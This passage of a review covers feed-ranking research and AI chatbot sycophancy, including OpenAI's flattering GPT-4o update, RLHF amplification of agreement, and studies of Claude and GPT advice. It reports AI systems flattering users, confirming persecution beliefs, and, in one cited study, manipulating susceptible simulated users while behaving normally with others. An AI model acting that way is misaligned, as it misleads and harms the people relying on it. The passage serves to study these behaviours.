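If engagement is a poor proxy for what users want, platforms could ask them and rank posts accordingly. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and selecting the ten that user most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those the algorithm had chosen.

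However, the simulated feed became less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from users' political opponents. It reduced hostility towards the user's own side but not towards the other side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore give people a more pleasant feed but also make it easier to avoid views they dislike.

Many tweets had the same rating, so the researchers partly solved the problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets that expressed less hostility towards political opponents. The resulting feed satisfied users' stated preferences equally well, contained much less divisive content and avoided the echo-chamber effect. The simulation had only about 20 tweets to choose from, so the results may differ on a platform with millions, where civil posts from the other side might be easier to find.

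Platforms can also ask users about their values in general instead of about each post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users choose how much weight their feed gives to different values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users created feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from their existing feeds.

A more detailed account of someone's preferences does not always produce a better feed. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports on feeds built from interviews with users. Participants overwhelmingly approved the written description of their preferences but did not prefer the resulting feed to a simpler baseline. One problem was that the interviews identified what people cared about but not what mattered most to them, so a feed that correctly prioritised a few preferences could do better than one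 based on a long list. The researchers have since added a step in which users rank their preferences.

In theory, an algorithm can sometimes help a person more if it doesn't match their preferences exactly. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies algorithms that narrow down a set of options before a person makes the final choice. In one example, Alice has three routes and would benefit only from taking the first. She mistakes the second route for the best 10% of the time, and otherwise chooses correctly. If a map app ranks the routes by her true preferences and shows her the top two, she can still make this mistake. If the app instead ranks the third route above the second, it will show her the first and third, and she will always choose correctly.

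The mismatch helps Alice because the app's errors differ from hers and the app still includes the best route. An app that left out that route would make her worse off. Similarly, a feed could help a user by leaving out the posts that most tempt them to keep scrolling. But the result gives little support to engagement ranking, because an algorithm that learns from impulsive choices tends to repeat the user's errors.

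### A trial of five alternative rankings

A platform could rank posts by their expected effect on society instead of asking users what they want. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this during and after the 2024 US election campaign. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the new rankings or to the platforms' usual ones. A browser extension changed the feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Most of the new rankings aimed to promote "bridging" posts, which help people with different politics understand each other.

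| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning up the feed | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved insults and moral outrage down | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of either party | Not significant |
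| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points. This is small, but it would offset around two and a half years of growth in the gap, which has widened by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

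With the changed rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X suggests that its usual ranking did not maximise the time people spent there. A platform may therefore be able to reduce polarisation without losing engagement.

However, an index of users' recent experiences on the platforms fell slightly, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may have found the news upsetting or the unexpected opinions unpleasant, or may have missed the posts that these rankings replaced. Add News was among the best rankings for reducing polarisation but among the worst for users' experience. Someone has to decide which of these outcomes matters more, and measuring engagement more accurately would not settle that.

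The diversified feed on Bluesky showed people less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election they reported enjoying the platform more. The two experiments used different rankings and different measures of experience, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that people may mind a feed that reduces the influence of extreme users less than one that replaces the political posts they would normally see.

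The extension in the five-ranking trial worked only on desktop computers, although people mostly use social media on phones. It also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, too few to give politicians and journalists a reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a whole platform changed its ranking, but they could not test this.

### Giving users more control

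Users can try to influence an engagement-based feed by ignoring posts they do not want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how much effort this takes. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has a reflective and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to start watching or listening to something, and the impulsive self determines how long the user continues.

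Suppose someone wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Once they start listening, they listen to the singer for 10 minutes on average and to calm music for only 4. If they accept both whenever they are offered, an app that maximises listening time will recommend the singer. To get calm music instead, they have to keep accepting it but accept the singer less than 40% of the time, because at 40% the singer also averages 4 minutes per recommendation (0.4 × 10). Each time they refuse, they give up a song they would have enjoyed in return for better recommendations later.

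Repeatedly refusing content to influence future recommendations is worthwhile only for users who care enough about those recommendations. Shirali proves that users whose foresight falls below a threshold end up serving the algorithm's objective instead of their own. This threshold can be high, but it drops substantially if users can express a preference in another way, such as clicking an extra button to show that they do not want something. The click must take some effort, though only a little. The model assumes that the algorithm responds optimally to what users do, so real platforms may be harder to influence.

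*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) explains that Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe the main factors that determine what they recommend and to let users change their settings where there are several options. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer a feed, such as a chronological one, that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour).

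Whether the option helps depends on how many people use it and what it changes. Auditors of Facebook and Instagram checked that users could find and change the setting, but this does not show that users understood it or noticed a difference in their feeds. In the US experiment on X, 76% of participants had started on the algorithmic feed, the default. Switching to the chronological feed for seven weeks did not reverse the political effects associated with the algorithm. An alternative feed may therefore help people more if they choose it before they follow accounts that the algorithm recommends.

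The law also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their designs, including for people who never change the default. In February 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's concern that infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode", which closely resembles system 1 in the model above. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission also objected to infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram.

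In November 2026, the Commission made a further preliminary finding against TikTok, about the ranking itself. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that TikTok's feed repeatedly recommends videos similar to those a user has already engaged with. Someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image can therefore be shown a long series of them. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor took effective measures to reduce it.

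## The GPT-4o update trained partly on users' approval

Chatbot developers also collect users' reactions. OpenAI, for example, lets people rate ChatGPT's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after training it partly on these ratings. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, as the quickest way to limit the damage. On Monday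 it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

### How ratings become rewards

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then train it on examples of good replies. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's signals include whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

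Human opinion often enters through a preference model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. It gives each reply a score, r. In the widely used Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training fits the scores to people's choices. If people choose A over B 60% of the time, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The score reflects how often people preferred A but not why. If they preferred it because it agreed with them, the preference model will reward agreement.

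Researchers had found evidence of this before the GPT-4o update. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2023 analysis by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues of preference data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. People were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising against preference models sometimes made replies agree with users at the expense of truthfulness. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models directly on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the most susceptible users while behaving normally with the rest.

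Training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reply's reward, and β is how strongly training favours replies with higher rewards.

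Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, which gives it a lead of 0.41. (These numbers are invented.)

| Strength of training (β) | Replies that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

Raters preferred the correction 40% of the time, but the most strongly trained model gives it only 4% of the time. The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the mistake before training. If that rate had been only 0.1%, a β of 5 would raise it to less than 1%. Training therefore increases agreement only slightly in a model that almost always states the facts correctly, whatever the user believes.

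In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and changed models' behaviour in every configuration tested. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 30%, but would not remove the sycophancy the model already had. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so the analysis applies less directly to personal advice, where there may be no agreed right answer.

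### When approval outweighs quality

The GPT-4o update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how this could happen. Someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on approval. If approval has a share w of the total weight, the candid reply's reward is

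0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

and the flattering reply's reward is

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The two are equal when w is one third. Above that, training favours flattery.

| Approval's share of the weight | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A developer can pass this threshold without changing the weight on quality. If quality keeps a weight of 1 and the developer adds approval with a weight of 0.5, approval has a third of the total weight. Small changes can also add up. Suppose two teams each propose a change that gives approval a weight of 0.3. The candid reply still scores higher with either change alone, but the two together give approval a weight of 0.6, and the flattering reply then scores higher.

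In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the update's changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

OpenAI published no weights, so outsiders cannot tell how close the earlier model was to such a tipping point or how much of the change came from the ratings. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which critics also see as a weakness of feeds ranked by engagement.

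### Why OpenAI launched the update anyway

Before a launch, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. For this update, the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it.

The company's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and how much people use the model. The test of the update therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new training rewarded. If ratings favoured flattery, the training would make the model flatter users more, and this would appear as an improvement in the test. An audit of the hospital algorithm's cost predictions would have had the same weakness.

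OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no pre-launch test measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

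OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against the impressions of a few testers. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, and a company that withheld every update that seemed odd to a few employees would release very little. But the testers' doubts deserved extra weight because they were the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval or on tests designed for other problems.

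### How users rate conversations that put their judgement at risk

OpenAI did not publish the ratings themselves. Some evidence about what such ratings reward comes from Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone "disempowered":

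- **Reality distortion:** the user could come to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms that their relatives are spying on them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets Claude make moral judgements for them, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

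Claude models rated the conversations, so no researcher had to read them. In a validation test, more than 95% of these ratings were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the approximate rates.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
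| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate and severe cases were concentrated in personal topics, making up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

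Reality distortion most often happened through sycophantic validation and rarely through outright fabrication. In some severe cases, Claude answered claims of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users generally asked for this validation and then built on it.

Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. This held across topics, so it does not simply reflect users rating personal conversations highly.

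Approval was well below average in conversations with signs that value judgement distortion or action distortion had actually occurred. These signs often included regret, such as a user saying that a message they had sent "wasn't me". But when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average, probably because they still held those beliefs.

After the incident, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Asking people again a month later might reveal that they regret a message, but it would be less likely to reveal a false belief they have never discovered.

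The ratings have other limitations. They came only from people who chose to give them, and each applied to a whole conversation. The researchers also could not tell how the same person would have rated a more candid reply.

The study mainly measures the potential for harm. The researchers could not see what people did after a conversation or what their values were, and someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may be glad they did. In the main sample, 0.048% of conversations contained signs that reality distortion had occurred, and 0.018% contained signs of action distortion. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

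In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase could reflect changes in Claude, in its users or in who chose to leave ratings, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

### Testing a preference model

Instead of using thumbs ratings directly, developers can train a preference model on more careful judgements, which might correct for users' short-term preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and another Claude model judged which were disempowering.

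The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation. Suppose 30% of replies are disempowering and a preference model always scores them above the others. With N = 1, the chosen reply is disempowering 30% of the time. With N = 4, this rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, because a disempowering reply is chosen whenever at least one of the four is disempowering.

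The researchers used a preference model of this kind and its exact opposite as reference points for judging a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Optimising for the standard model's scores did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

The standard model's scores therefore did not show the strong preference that users' ratings had suggested, but they did not counteract it either. In the business plan example, this would be like giving the candid and flattering replies the same quality score, so any weight on approval would give the flattering reply the higher total score. The result is tentative, because the prompts were unrepresentative and the AI judge sometimes classified similar replies differently for no apparent reason.

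### What developers changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some users try new models early. These commitments address how OpenAI missed the problem more directly than how training caused it.

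When training GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In effect, this penalised flattering replies to offset the approval they might win. On prompts that resembled real use, the latest GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model.

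OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training target, so part of this improvement could come from the models learning what the scoring system penalised. Early A/B tests on real conversations are somewhat reassuring, since sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations of AI models, describes a backlash when GPT-5 replaced the older models in ChatGPT. Users complained that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic, while GPT-4o had been more personable. A user's rating does not distinguish warmth from sycophancy, so a developer that reduces sycophancy may lose approval for also reducing warmth.

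In October 2025, OpenAI widened its tests to related problems by introducing evaluations for mental health and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of emotional reliance among under-18s. The system card also states that models should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with them.

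Anthropic studied when its models were most sycophantic. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's replies and 9% when they did not. Users pushed back most often when the subject was relationships, doing so in 21% of those conversations.

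Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial training scenarios about relationships. Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. This replaces users' approval with an AI's judgement, and is useful only if both the principles and the judgement are sound.

To test the new models, Anthropic gave them the opening parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so these openings made it harder for them to be candid. When discussing relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other personal topics too. Many things change between model versions, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

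In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A chatbot that discourages every good idea would be no more useful to someone with a business plan than one that praises every bad idea.

There is no common scale for comparing companies' models, because each developer uses its own prompts and graders. Independent benchmarks can also produce conflicting rankings. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures how readily models give way when users dispute a fact, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures behaviour such as validating users and accepting their framing of a problem.

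## Chatbot advice on conflicts, life decisions and money

A sycophancy score describes a chatbot's replies, but not their effect on the people who read them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. The article concentrates on disputes between people, where the chatbot is usually given only one side's account.

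### How often models take the user's side

The researchers gave 11,587 prompts to 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. They calculated how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected it.

Some prompts were general requests for advice that people had also answered. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of their answers, and Cheng and colleagues report that the models' average was 48% higher. This seems to mean 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%, because their chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. But the median model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests.

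Other prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Random guessing would give about the same result, so the general requests are better evidence that models favour the user.

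The last group of prompts described potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent documents or copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed 47% of these actions.

### Affirming and critical replies compared

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, publishing their plans before they collected the data. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. Forum users had voted that the author of each post was to blame, but GPT-4o had not blamed the author. Participants did not know about the vote. They read a reply that defended or criticised their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute.

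In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and another to disapprove of them. The affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were, on a 7-point scale, among people who received affirming replies than among those who received critical ones.

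| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with varied tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with varied source (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. The study's closest measure of behaviour was the messages participants wrote. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of people who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones.

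People nevertheless preferred the affirming replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A developer that trained a model on such ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would therefore reward replies that made people less willing to apologise.

### Why a neutral tone and an AI label did not help

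In the first experiment, some replies were warm and informal, while others were neutral and machine-like. The tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, probably because it did not change the verdict. Affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and rewriting a reply in a neutral tone does not add that point of view.

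In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI had written all of them. People trusted the replies less and rated them lower when they believed an AI was the author, but the replies influenced them just as much. Knowing the source may lower someone's opinion of an adviser without giving them a reason to doubt a particular verdict. An AI label could even suggest impartiality. Affirming replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "fair" or "honest".

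Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested more explicit labels. They repeated the live chat with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to an affirming chatbot. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Others were warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective, but they felt no less in the right and no more willing to repair the conflict. Adding that such agreement can harm relationships did not help either.

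These results do not rule out a small benefit, with the warnings reducing people's sense of being right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings change people's considered opinion of a chatbot, but that the chatbot may influence them by making them feel understood, which the warnings did not reduce. People may also accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them.

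### The missing neutral condition

Cheng and colleagues compared affirming replies only with critical ones, so they could not separate the effects of the two. In the live chat, the 1.04-point difference in people's sense of being right could have come from the affirming chatbot raising it, the critical one lowering it, or both. The researchers explain that a neutral condition is hard to create because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

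A later project created a neutral chatbot by using a second model to remove validating language from the chatbot's replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report a test with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. The test measured different outcomes from the original study, so it is not a failed replication, but it gives a reason to suspect that the critical replies in the original study produced some of the effect.

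In a longer study from the same project, 1,364 people spent three weeks either talking regularly with a chatbot about personal matters or in a control group that did not. Those who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral version. They spent as much time with other people, but became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. In a separate test, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

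These comparisons with a neutral chatbot do not show whether people would do better without any chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) raised this objection in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and included people who decided alone. Their 1,510 US participants each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how much to invest in a fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it.

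After talking to the chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than people who had decided alone. They should have ended up further apart if sycophancy made people more extreme. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened this convergence but did not reverse it. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something useful from the conversation and allowed for the chatbot's bias. On questions with a right answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 SD. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, so the preference for agreement may have a limit.

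Most of these decisions involved small sums or were hypothetical. People may find it easier to discount a chatbot's biased advice about an investment than its assurance that they treated a friend well.

### Whose judgement should a chatbot match?

The comparison with human answers also depends on which humans the researchers chose. Shaoshuai Meng's *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter in *Science*, accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions parts of the method. Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026) quotes Meng's objection that highly rated online comments may not reflect real social interactions, in which people are often sycophantic too. For example, a friend who hears about an argument might take the speaker's side as readily as a chatbot does.

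In their published reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Cheng and colleagues defend the use of strangers with no stake in the dispute, on the grounds that many people treat AI as a neutral outside opinion. They had obtained similar results using judgements from paid online workers. They agree that no single group of humans is a perfect comparison, and say it is an open question whether people closer to the user would differ from AI more or less.

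The choice of baseline matters less for the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply. But they have a related problem, because greater willingness to apologise is not always an improvement. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit vote gave some reason to think an apology was due, but in the live chats nobody independently judged who was at fault. Some participants may have been right, and the critical chatbot may have made them feel guilty unnecessarily.

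The experiments also measured intentions immediately after a single session, so they do not show whether anyone later apologised to the person they had argued with. All participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may have different expectations about when to apologise or how bluntly to criticise.

### Following GPT-4o's advice in daily life

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, asked people what they had done after receiving advice from a chatbot. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which began with 2,302 UK adults in July 2025. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen comparison group talked to it about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

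In the groups that discussed personal problems, 75.6% of participants said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

People were not clearly less likely to follow advice when more was at stake. The researchers used a language model to rate how consequential the main piece of advice each person received was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60% of people given high-stakes advice followed it. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems, but 62% of those who described their problem as very severe also followed the advice.

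Luettgau and colleagues worry that people are no more cautious about relying on AI when the stakes are higher. But following high-stakes advice is over-reliance only if the advice is wrong, and the trial did not test whether each recommendation was the best one for that person. An automated filter did check every reply for harm and replaced those it flagged. A later review found that 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, which ordinary chatbots may lack, 22 participants would have seen at least one.

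To test personalisation, the trial gave half of the people who discussed personal problems a version of the chatbot with access to their demographic details, survey responses and answers to questions about their situation. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. Because the trial assigned personalisation at random, this result is better evidence of cause and effect than the results on stakes and severity. The trial did not test a chatbot that remembers months of conversations, which would know much more about a user.

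Overall, sycophancy did not predict whether people followed the chatbot's advice, but in an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow it when the chatbot had flattered them more.

The advice had no detectable lasting effect on well-being, which the researchers measured by combining several questionnaires about mood, health and social life. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately after the conversation than those who had discussed hobbies, but two to three weeks later there was no detectable difference. At that point, people who had used the personalised chatbot were doing slightly better than those who had used the standard version, but no better than the hobby group.

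Those who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but the same was true for advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better for other reasons. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how they would have fared without one.

### A simulated lifetime of financial advice

Economists have a more definite standard for financial advice. According to life cycle theory, people should keep their spending fairly steady even when their income changes, save for emergencies, invest in a broad range of shares, and keep a smaller proportion of their money in shares later in life. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, tested how closely people would follow this pattern if they took a chatbot's advice every year.

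The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts, which described their finances, asked how much to spend and asked how to invest. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. In each simulated year, the procedure had four steps:

1. A computer selected prompts by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures with those of the simulated person.
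2. GPT-5.2 replied with advice.
3. A second model converted the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The simulation added random events, such as a pay rise, a job loss or a fall in share prices, and moved on to the next year.

In one example, a 26-year-old has an after-tax income of $62,223 and asks how to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. The second model converts this advice into $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for safe savings and $12,445 for a broad share fund.

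A third of the real participants owned no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, almost everyone invested in shares, and virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. The proportion of simulated wealth held in shares fell after about age 45, as it should under the theory. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

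In Blumberg (2026), *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, Tim de Silva points out that developers do not train these models to improve people's finances. He suggests that the models nevertheless favour saving because much of the text they were trained on is about how people save too little.

The advice was also too cautious about spending after a job loss. When income in the simulation fell by about half, recommended spending fell by a similar proportion, even for people with enough savings to avoid such a large cut. In the theory's solution, spending hardly falls, because the savings are meant to cover the lost income.

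GPT-5.2 also seldom told people to rebalance their investments. Suppose someone has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds. If the shares rise by 50%, they make up $90,000 of $130,000, or 69% of the total instead of 60%. An investor who wanted to keep the original level of risk would sell some shares, but GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings rather than on changing their existing investments.

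The advice often relied on rules of thumb. Almost a third of recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and more than 98% of retirement withdrawals were at most 4% of a person's wealth. As a result, people saved a great deal and spent too little of it in old age.

Economists use a discount factor to measure how much satisfaction next year is worth compared with the same satisfaction now. It is normally below 1. The factor that best fits GPT-5.2's advice is 1.034, which means satisfaction 20 years from now would count almost twice as much as satisfaction today (1.034²⁰ ≈ 1.95). Choukhmane and colleagues consider this unrealistic, although advice to save too much might help people who save less than they are told to.

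### How the prompt changes the financial advice

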